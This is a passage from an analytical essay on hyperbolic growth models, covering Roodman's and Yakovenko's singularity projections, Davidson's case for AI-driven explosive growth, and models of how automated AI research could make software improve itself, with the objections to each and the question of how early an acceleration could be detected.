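The physicist Victor Yakovenko examined how exceptional those circumstances were in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He divides the record into stages:

- Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially and took 2,800 years to increase by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today.
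- From then until about 1700, growth accelerated gently, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. On that path, today's population would be about 0.8 billion.
- From about 1700 to 2000, growth was hyperbolic with B = 1, heading for a singularity in 2030.

On this account, the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to two thousand years of data describes only the last three hundred years. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industrialisation and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The relationship is close, but it does not show that fossil fuels caused the population growth, since a larger industrial population would also burn more fuel.

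His end date of 2000 is probably too late. He chose it because the inverse of population, 1/N, stopped following a straight line then, but this again tests the level of population rather than its growth rate. A hyperbola with B = 1 that goes to infinity in 2030 requires growth of 1/(2030 − t), or 2.5% a year in 1990 and 3.3% in 2000. Actual growth in those years was 1.6% and 1.3%. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) describes another analysis, of more than two hundred years of records, in which growth sped up before the 1950s.

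Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a peak. With C for a constant, his formula near the peak is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

When 2030 is far off, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is hyperbolic. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The projected population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The United Nations population figure for mid-2026 is already above the forecast's maximum, and the formula implies growth of only 0.4% in 2026, less than half the actual rate. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations, but that cannot explain the gap in growth. The formula comes from physics and does not include births, deaths or ages. Its symmetry forces a rapid decline, which the United Nations does not expect from projections that model all three.

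The paper also shows how poorly population data determine a singularity's date. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000. All three fit decently, because a small change in B could compensate for a later date.

### Projected dates for world output

Roodman projects GWP with a model that includes random shocks. He offers the results as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often growth changed in the past. On an inside view, which uses what we know about the present, such as slowing population growth, he expects world growth of 2.5% a year or less later this century. The table gives his median dates for the singularity.

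| Data | B | Median date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | – |
| De Long's GWP series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | – |
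| Population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |

Roodman starts the fitted model at the last recorded level of output, and random shocks then produce many possible futures. The median is the date by which output has reached infinity in half of these futures. The parameters of his preferred fit imply that output reaches infinity between about 2039 and 2059 in 90% of them.

The standard error measures a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because Roodman estimated the parameters from only 35 observations. Slightly different values would move the median. Two standard errors on either side of 2047 give a range from 2031 to 2063.

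Both ranges assume that the model is correct. Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes is less than one in 10^69, which no one should treat as a real-world probability. Both ranges also take the data as given, apart from the lower weight on ancient observations. The choice of observations alone moves the median from 2041 to 2073. Errors in ancient output matter less. Scaling the early figures up or down by Roodman's uncertainty factor moves the median only to 2043 or 2050.

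The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate at which the curve starts. Ignoring shocks, the time left is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year,

1 / (0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years

Counted from 2019, this puts the singularity in 2080. The preferred median is only 28 years after 2019, which requires growth of

1 / (0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

The fitted equation gives an average growth rate of about 7% at 2019's level of output, though shocks make a typical path compound slightly more slowly. The world economy was then growing about half as fast. The 2047 projection therefore assumes that growth returns almost at once to a trend it had already fallen far below.

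However, starting from 3% requires cutting the constant s in the growth equation by more than half, which also lowers the implied growth rate at every earlier date. The curve would then give growth of 0.2% a year in 1820 and 0.7% in 1950, compared with recorded rates of 0.8% and 4.6% over the following decades. The 2080 date makes sense only if something has permanently reduced s while leaving B unchanged, and nothing in the fit supports that.

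The date of the projected singularity depends heavily on the starting point. The population fit has almost the same B as the GWP fit, but its singularity comes 128 years later because the growth it implies at the 2019 population is 1.2% a year, close to the actual rate. The fit still projects rising growth, whereas actual population growth has been falling since 1968.

The next table follows the GWP projection from 2019, again with B = 0.55 and no shocks.

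| Year | Years left | Growth rate (% a year) | Output (2019 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 2026 | 21 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| 2033 | 14 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 2041 | 6 | 30 | 16 |
| 2046 | 1 | 180 | 430 |

Most of the increase comes in the last few years, where the equation is least credible. But the projection already differs sharply from ordinary forecasts by 2026, so we can start checking it long before 2047.

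### Growth since 1960

To check the model against history, Roodman refitted it using only the data before each observation, then calculated where that observation fell within the range of predictions. The earliest fits often failed for lack of data, but later ones were stable from around 1500. Output in the first century of the Industrial Revolution was near the top of the predicted range, and output since 1960 has been near the bottom.

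Fitting the model to all the data up to 2019 shows the recent change more clearly. From 1960 onward, each of the seven observations falls at a lower percentile of the model's predicted distribution than the one before. Seven unrelated percentiles would come in descending order only once in 5,040 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Roodman noticed the pattern after seeing the results. Still, each prediction starts from the latest recorded output, so a single bad decade cannot account for the whole decline; growth repeatedly failed to accelerate as the economy got larger.

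The projected date has also moved back almost as fast as time has passed. With data up to 2000, the preferred method put the singularity 31 years ahead. With nineteen more years of data, it was still 28 years ahead. De Long's series gave a median date of 2022, which passed without a singularity. That is weak evidence against the model by itself, since half of its projected paths reach infinity later, but growth had also not risen towards the rates that should come before a singularity.

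Growth since 2019 continues the pattern. Output fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and rebounded in 2021. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose growth rates Roodman used for the last years of his series, puts 2024 growth at 3.3% in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). Its estimates for 2025 are 3.4% or 3.5%, depending on the revision. The Australian Industry Group (2026) reports that the IMF's July forecast was 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

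The conflict in the Middle East explains part of the slowdown in 2026, but only a small part of the gap between the IMF's forecast and the projection. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.1% and would have forecast 3.4% without the war, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). Roodman's preferred fit implies growth of about 8% at the present level of output.

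On the path in the table above, output in 2026 is 69% higher than in 2019, whereas seven years of 3% growth would raise it by 23%. These seven years alone do not refute the model, because it allows such large shocks that output would grow this slowly in roughly 15% of its futures. They matter more because they continue the run of low observations since 1960. Restarting the preferred fit from 2026 output, with the same parameters, moves the median year from 2047 to about 2051. Re-estimating the parameters would probably delay it further.

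The fit to GWP per person can also be tested soon, because its median date is 2028. It implies that average income was already growing by nearly 8% a year in 2019. The actual rate is a little over 2%, since output is growing by about 3% a year and population by 0.8%. Roodman considered this fit poor even on past data.

### Reasons to discount the extrapolation

In a report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed Roodman's projection and examined whether growth could become explosive, meaning 30% a year or more, by 2100. He explains why many curves fitted to the long record show growth reaching that rate by then. In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a curve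 that continues the pattern reaches 30% within decades.

He discounts this extrapolation mainly because it projects forward a feedback loop that he thinks ended with the demographic transition, which he dates to about 1880. After the transition, he argues, higher output no longer led to more people and more ideas, and the combined returns to capital and technology were too weak to keep growth accelerating.

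This explanation fits the timing of the model's errors fairly well, although world growth kept rising for decades after 1880. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes the rise between 1900 and 1960 to poorer countries catching up. World population growth was also increasing until it peaked in 1968, at about the time the percentiles in Roodman's check start to decline. A model based on the old feedback loop should begin to overpredict growth at roughly that point, though the coincidence does not prove that population caused the errors.

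Davidson also takes into account that the data on recent steady growth at the frontier are much better than the data on ancient output. He therefore relies more on the recent trend for the near future. He gives more weight to the long acceleration for the more distant future, because the longer history includes earlier changes in growth.

Economists' forecasts are much closer to the recent trend. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not ask about extreme outcomes, so it is better evidence of what economists expect when they start from recent growth than of how they would judge the longer record.

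Davidson gives at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause explosive growth this century by replacing people in the broken feedback loop. He also gives at least a 25% chance that growth will slow until the world economy takes about 50 years to double. Both figures are personal judgements, but he takes several theories of growth into account, whereas Roodman's 10^69 depends on one equation being correct.

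### What an infinite projection can mean

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He considers three things his model omits that would matter more as growth sped up.

Each improvement takes time to help produce the next, and this delay rules out infinite output but not enormous output. Roodman thinks a model can safely ignore the delay when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.

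The model also ignores how people would change their behaviour, because it keeps fixed rules for how much output goes into machines, education, research and children. In an economy that doubled every year, people might consume much more of their output or avoid investments that had become dangerous. Fixed rules are less of a problem in a model that settles into steady growth, because conditions there change slowly.

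The model's remaining omission is the physical limit on energy. Production turns concentrated energy into waste heat, and the Earth receives usable energy from the Sun and its own interior at a limited rate. Roodman concludes that this effectively caps output. His model does include a fixed stock of natural resources, but it has too little weight in production to cap output, so it slows growth without preventing an explosion.

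A physical cap would keep output from becoming infinite, but it would not necessarily prevent explosive growth. On the simplified path above, growth reaches 30% a year when output is about 16 times its 2019 level. A cap at 100 times the 2019 level would not take effect until about 2045, after growth had passed 80% a year. Physical limits therefore count against an explosion only if they apply at output levels fairly close to today's, or if growth damages the resources that production needs.

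Roodman simulated the second possibility. He let resources recover slowly by themselves while production depleted them:

yearly change in resources = 0.001 × resources − 0.01 × output

Resources grow while output is less than a tenth of the resource stock and shrink once output is more than that. Output is low at first, so resources slowly accumulate, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. As output accelerates, it depletes resources faster than they can recover. The stock collapses and output falls to zero with it.

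Roodman chose the two coefficients for illustration, so the simulation does not measure how likely a collapse is. The result also depends on how resources enter production. Output depends on resources raised to the power 0.1, so losing 99.9% of them only halves output, all else equal. The simulated economy can therefore keep growing until its resources are almost gone, with no one responding to the shortage. Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic, partly because real people would respond. The simulation does show that a model can produce accelerating growth without infinite output, so the infinities in simpler versions are not a sufficient reason to reject all such models.

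He interprets the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. Output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because of resource depletion, a pandemic or a nuclear war. But if ideas are as hard to find as modern American data suggest, his model is unstable only while population responds to output. The case for another acceleration therefore depends on whether people can use output to produce something that does the work of additional researchers.

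## Adding AI to the model

AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. If AI systems can do research and other work, companies can invest output in more of them, so higher output again leads to more workers, even if people have few children.

Davidson illustrates this with an extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and investment can increase AI labour without limit. He reaches the same result by treating AI as capital. Adding laptops to an economy eventually stops raising output because no one is left to use them, but an AI system can replace both the laptop and its user. In many of the models he reviews, the crucial condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, which means that enough capital, perhaps a very large amount,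 can fully replace any worker.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the argument in 2023 and identified three ways AI could make growth explosive. An AI workforce could restore increasing returns, it could expand much faster than a human population, and rapid automation could raise output sharply within a short period. They considered nine counterarguments and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

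*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the mathematics back to 1985, when the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up progress in computing.

### When the closed loop accelerates

Let X stand for all the inputs that people can buy with output, and σ for their combined share of output. Other inputs, such as land, stay fixed. Output is then

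Y = A × X^σ

Research effort comes from the same pool of purchased inputs, so it rises in proportion to X:

new ideas per year = δ × X^λ × A^φ

If λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values Jones derived from American data, then keeping technology's growth rate constant when technology doubles requires eight times as much research effort, X. Whether the economy can supply that much depends on σ.

| | Output can buy only machines (σ = 0.3) | Output can also buy AI workers (σ = 0.9) |
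|---|---|---|
| Increase in X needed to keep technology growing at the same rate | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Resulting increase in output | 3.7-fold | 13-fold |
| Investment relative to X | Falls by about half | Rises by about 60% |
| Growth | Slows | Accelerates |

In the first column, output rises too little to sustain the larger stock of inputs, so X grows by less than the required eightfold and technological growth slows. In the second, output rises faster than X, so investment expands X by more than eightfold, which also speeds up research.

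The general condition follows from asking when growth would be constant. If output and X both grow at rate g, technology has to supply the remaining (1 − σ) × g of output growth. The idea production function lets technology grow at λ × g / (1 − φ). Growth accelerates if this is more than enough, which means

λ / (1 − φ) + σ > 1

With λ = 1, this is the simplest form of Roodman's instability condition. If AI can do every job, σ is one minus land's share, so the condition becomes λ/(1 − φ) > land's share. In Kremer's model, growth in a Malthusian world accelerates under the same condition, so full automation brings back the condition that applied before the demographic transition.

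This is why Davidson does not accept that ideas becoming harder to find would rule out explosive growth. With a land share of one-tenth, even the low estimates of φ from American data satisfy the condition. But the condition does not determine how fast growth would accelerate, which depends on how much AI workers cost and how much output people invest in them.

### How the share of automated tasks changes the result

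Full automation is an extreme assumption, so suppose instead that AI can do a share f of the tasks in both production and research. Let labour receive 60% of output, machines 30% and land 10%. Assume also that each task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it becomes. Purchased inputs then account for 0.3 + 0.6f of output, and only the share f of research effort responds to output. Growth accelerates if

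f × λ/(1 − φ) + 0.3 + 0.6f > 1

The table again uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, with the human population growing by 1% a year.

| Share of tasks automated | Left side of the condition | Long-run growth of output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 1.00 | No constant rate |
| 100% | 1.23 | Accelerates without limit |

Automating the first half of all tasks adds only 0.7 percentage points to growth, while going from 50% to 70% adds another four. Below the threshold, each addition to output produces further additions that shrink toward zero. Close to the threshold, they shrink very slowly, so they add up to much more. Decades of automation with little effect on growth are therefore weak evidence about what nearly complete automation would do.

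The assumption about spending favors AI. If the remaining human tasks are essential and hard to speed up, they take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Davidson describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Keeping growth high in that model requires either continually automating more tasks or automating all of them.

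### Software that improves itself

A narrower version of the loop could run inside AI companies without any increase in world output. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the idea production function, with A as the quality of AI software and L as research effort. (They write β for 1 − φ.)

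They assume that AI has taken over all AI research and that research effort is proportional to software quality. The reason is simplest if better software means cheaper software. When an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. If better software instead means more capable AI systems, proportionality is a guess, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable. Substituting A for L gives

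growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − (1 − φ))

The exponent is the scale effect, B, for software. It is positive if

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

This ratio is the return to research effort, the percentage by which software eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. The test is much stricter than the one for a fully automated economy, where the ratio only has to exceed land's share. In that economy, output can be invested in more of almost everything, including chips. Here the number of chips is fixed, so any increase in research effort has to come from better software.

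For parameter values, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so the return is 1.39 and B is 0.39. The rest of the calculation takes four steps:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.
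- A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The same equation reaches infinity after 19 months. In any hyperbola of this kind, growth is ten times as fast once nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed, so the projection relies on the equation until shortly before it must fail.

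The estimates of the return are also imprecise. The 90% ranges for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below one. If λ were 0.73 and 1 − φ were 1, each doubling would take 21% longer than the last.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. Ord restricts λ to one or less, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If we lower λ to one, we should also lower 1 − φ to keep the return, λ/(1 − φ), at 1.39. Leaving 1 − φ at 1.01 would wrongly put the return just below one. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, the usual model is used to infer whether progress will explode by comparing past growth in software quality with growth in research effort. This comparison identifies the ratio much better than it identifies λ or φ separately. With the ratio held at 1.39 and λ set to one,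 B falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. The value of λ therefore affects the date a good deal, but not whether progress accelerates.

The AI workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models produce). In a benchmark of AI research, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems.

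### Linking software to the rest of the economy

Advances in other fields can help software research sustain acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. For instance, better chips let companies run more AI systems that do software research, and better AI software helps to design chips. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

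A simplified example with two sectors shows how they can help each other. Suppose that AI research labour is proportional to software quality times chip quality, that the number of chips is fixed, and that each sector has its own return to research effort. Growth accelerates if

(share of software research automated × return in software) + (share of chip research automated × return in chips) > 1

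If the return in software is 0.8, software research cannot sustain acceleration even when AI does all of it. Data from Bloom and colleagues suggest a much higher return for chips. Transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, a ratio of about 5. Automating only 5% of chip research therefore adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to software's 0.8, for a total of 1.05.

Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The timing depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the result means that a singularity might require little automation outside software research. Hardware progress takes longer than software progress, however, because a better chip design helps only after someone has manufactured the chips.

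Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI can do the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are judgements, but their order makes sense, since building more chips does not require a steady supply of new ideas.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in 2025, covers more of the path to full automation. In the model, investment in chips and software increases the computing power available for AI, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Chips running AI then take over those tasks, output rises, and part of it pays for further investment. Adjustment costs make rapid investment expensive, so companies cannot immediately turn all the world's savings into data centres. Users choose the parameters,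 so the results are scenarios, not estimates of when growth will accelerate.

### How strong the software loop is now

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough with people still doing much of the research. They call the threshold self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

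- **The return to research.** They set it at 1, because both the efficiency of AI training and the effort spent on improving it have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm.
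- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and the existing data hardly measure it.

The first two quantities determine how large the third has to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

A score one point higher would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

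To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

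At 9% a point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. A loop this weak cannot sustain acceleration by itself, but it still speeds up progress. Each 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Growth in outside inputs would therefore produce more than twice as much progress in the long run as without the loop.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% a point. If the true gain was only twofold, the same timing would give 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration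 in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is compatible with Chan and colleagues' estimate. In Chan and colleagues' model, full automation means that doubling software quality doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling currently raises research effort by a little under 50%. Using a return of 1.39 instead of 1 would lower their threshold from 15% to 11%, still above the estimated 9%.

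Even a self-sustaining loop might not raise GWP much. AI could become extremely good at improving its own training while remaining mediocre at other work, partly because computers can check whether a program runs faster much more easily than whether a business plan is sound. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could spread to other work if a narrow system discovered, for example, how to learn new skills from very little data.

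### Why historical and industry estimates are not interchangeable

The same symbols appear in models of ancient populations and of AI companies, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Evidence | What counts as technology | What counts as research effort | λ/(1 − φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | World population over a million years, plus modern growth rates | Productivity of the world economy | Everyone alive | 2 |
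| Jones | American economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | R&D spending divided by wages | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Chan and colleagues | Three fields of AI research | Efficiency of AI software | Authors of research papers | 1.39 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier AI development in recent years | Efficiency of AI training | Staff and computing power | 1 |

All four estimates meet the condition for a fully automated economy, where the ratio only has to exceed a land share of about one-tenth. The choice of data matters much more for software alone, where the required value is one. The American figures are far below that, and Cunningham and colleagues assume a ratio of exactly one.

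Swapping one kind of estimate for another can change a result substantially. In the example with a varying share of automated tasks, growth accelerated once AI could do 75% of them. With the ratio from Chan and colleagues, the threshold falls to 35%. But using that ratio assumes people would find better ways to farm, build and treat disease as readily as AI researchers have found better ways to train models. Equally, American data on crop yields and medicine cannot show whether AI researchers have already found the easiest improvements in software.

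Another problem with estimates from the AI industry is that researchers measured software progress while computing power was growing quickly. Some methods, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues think some gains from extra computing power may therefore have been counted as software progress, which would make the return look too high. Their figures also leave out much of the progress made after a model's initial training, which could make the return look too low.

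The scale effect fitted to world history is no substitute either. Roodman's B of 0.55 combines the effect of research with the response of population, machines and education to output. AI workers would have different costs and could multiply much faster than people. The B for software is 0.39, not far from his figure, but this is a coincidence and confirms neither estimate. The historical fits are relevant to AI mainly because of their mechanism, in which more output leads to more workers. To the extent that they show growth accelerating in this way, they give some reason to expect acceleration if more output leads to more AI workers.

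### Objections to an AI-driven acceleration

Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that AI will become capable enough this century to replace human workers in the loop, and a more than one-third chance of explosive growth if it does. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of more than 10%. The first estimate, from 2021, now looks low, since Chan and colleagues report that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. The second depends on whether something else would hold growth back.

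**Humans may still have to do some tasks.** Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does part of the work 100 times as fast. If AI does half of the work, the project still takes about 50 days. At 90% it takes about 11 days, and at 99% about two. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Software may have similar bottlenecks. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency.

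Davidson replies that people may eventually automate every essential task or reorganise work to avoid the rest, and that growth could rise a great deal for a time even if they do not. Some people may always want a human carer, for example, but this would limit output without slowing research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues note that no one has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they matter.

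**Research needs experiments.** More AI researchers may not speed up progress if they have to wait for computer time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Better algorithms do not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can often predict the results of large runs from small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Whether it can is one of the main uncertainties about the software loop.

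Experiments outside computing are harder to speed up. AI can test a change to its own code immediately, but a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. These delays matter more for GWP than for software, because many discoveries that would raise output across the economy depend on physical experiments.

**Computing power, energy and data may run short.** The software loop seems to avoid the limits on computing power and energy, since it assumes a fixed number of chips. But some algorithms may work only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. In the broader loop, companies also have to build power stations, chip factories and data centres, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for them.

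Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, but this is much harder in fields without quick, reliable checks.

Davidson responds to general objections about physical limits by noting that bacteria can double in ten minutes, so complex systems can grow very quickly. This shows that no general law forbids fast growth, but an economy must first build infrastructure such as power grids, which bacteria don't need.

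**Each round of improvement takes time.** Large training runs can last three months or more, and companies then have to test and deploy the new system. Ord points out that a singularity would require the length of each round to approach zero, so any fixed minimum length rules it out. Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel research could delay a singularity, because more researchers cannot always replace work that has to happen in sequence.

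Growth can still accelerate without a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed deployment delay to the equation used by Chan and colleagues. In the long run, the total number of doublings in software quality is then multiplied by λ/(1 − φ) during each delay. With a ratio of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total would become almost four times as large each year. Software quality therefore no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, but a delay of months would not by itself keep growth at ordinary rates.

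The wider economy adds further delays as people learn to use new technology and companies reorganise. Davidson replies that managers already run companies growing by 30% a year and that China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for decades. But China was adopting technology that mostly existed elsewhere, and a company growing by 30% a year can draw workers and supplies from a slow-growing economy.

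**Governments and voters may slow AI down.** Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how fast AI capabilities can increase. But Davidson thinks the rewards for removing such barriers would be huge and that one permissive country would be enough for explosive growth.

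One country might be enough to develop the technology, but raising GWP growth to 30% would take more than one. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, a country producing a tenth of world output would have to grow by more than 270% in a year. It would also need chips, energy and materials from countries that might restrict exports. Regulation in a few large economies could therefore delay explosive GWP growth considerably, even if AI research continued to accelerate elsewhere.

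## Judging whether faster growth has begun

World output has grown by only about 3% a year since 2019. This is evidence against Roodman's fitted curve, but it is little help in judging whether a new acceleration is beginning, because an acceleration that started from today's growth rate would barely show in output for the first decade or two.

### Why output is a late signal

On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate after t years is

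g(t) = g₀ / (1 − B × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The table uses B = 0.55, roughly Roodman's preferred estimate, and a starting rate of 3%.

| Years from the start | Growth rate (% a year) | Output compared with steady 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Equal |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3% higher |
| 20 | 4.5 | 14% higher |
| 30 | 5.9 | 41% higher |
| 50 | 17 | 5.3 times as high |

After ten years on the hyperbolic path, output is only 3% higher than it would have been with steady 3% growth, and a single recession could erase that difference. If annual world growth varies independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is larger than the 0.3 points by which average growth on the hyperbolic path exceeds 3% in the first decade. An upward trend in the annual figures would take about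 25 years to reach twice its standard error.

An acceleration driven by AI could be much faster than this, but it would still be hard to detect early from output. An industry that makes up 0.25% of the economy and doubles every year would add a quarter of a percentage point to growth in its first year, half a point in its second and more than three points in its fifth. Detecting the change before then would require looking at earlier stages of the loop, such as research and investment.

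### How many improvements an observer has to see

Software is a better place to look because improvements may arrive every few weeks. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. In their model, each improvement raises software quality by the same percentage, and the waits between improvements are random. The average wait stays constant under steady growth but shrinks with each improvement under acceleration.

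Take improvements of 10% and a scale effect of 0.39, the value that Chan and colleagues' estimates imply for fully automated software research. Each improvement then makes the next ones arrive 1.1^0.39 = 1.038 times as fast. The observer can't see a change of 3.8% in any single wait, because the waits vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average. But the changes add up. After n improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by n × ℓ, where

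ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.037

The evidence against steady growth grows with the square of this gap, added up over all the waits so far, and is therefore proportional to ℓ² × n³. To have at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, the observer needs approximately

n = (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3) = 3.19 / 0.111 ≈ 29

improvements. (The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to the 5% error rate.) The formula is exact only for very small improvements, and a direct calculation gives 30. By then, software is about 17 times as good as at the start and improvements are arriving three times as fast.

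The next table converts the results into months, assuming software quality initially improves at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the observer can tell | Average months then left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
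| 900% (a tenfold jump) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the observer can detect acceleration while most of it is still ahead, but if it consists of a few big ones, the observer detects it almost too late to act on it.

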